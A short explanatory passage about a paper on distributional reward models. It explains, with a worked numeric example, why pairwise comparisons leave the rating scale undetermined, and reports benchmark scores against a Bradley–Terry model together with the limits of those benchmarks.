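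Comparisons alone do not determine the shape of these distributions. Suppose the preferred answer has a 60 percent chance of a rating of 7 and a 40 percent chance of a 4, and the other answer always gets a 5. The preferred answer wins 60 percent of the time, with an average rating of 5.8. Changing the 7 to a 9 raises the average to 7.0 but leaves the win rate the same. Stretching the scale can also turn a normal distribution into a skewed one without changing any win rate. To give the scale a meaning, the paper labels some answers as good, normal or bad and trains the model to rate each one within a matching range.

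The 32-billion-parameter version averaged 74.2 percent across four reward-model benchmarks, compared with 68.6 percent for a 27-billion-parameter Bradley–Terry model, although the Bradley–Terry model did better on two of the four. The two are also built on different language models. The benchmarks test whether a model picks the better answer, so the scores do not show whether the predicted distributions give more accurate reward sizes. Checking this would require evidence about sizes from outside the comparisons, such as careful ratings of the same answers.
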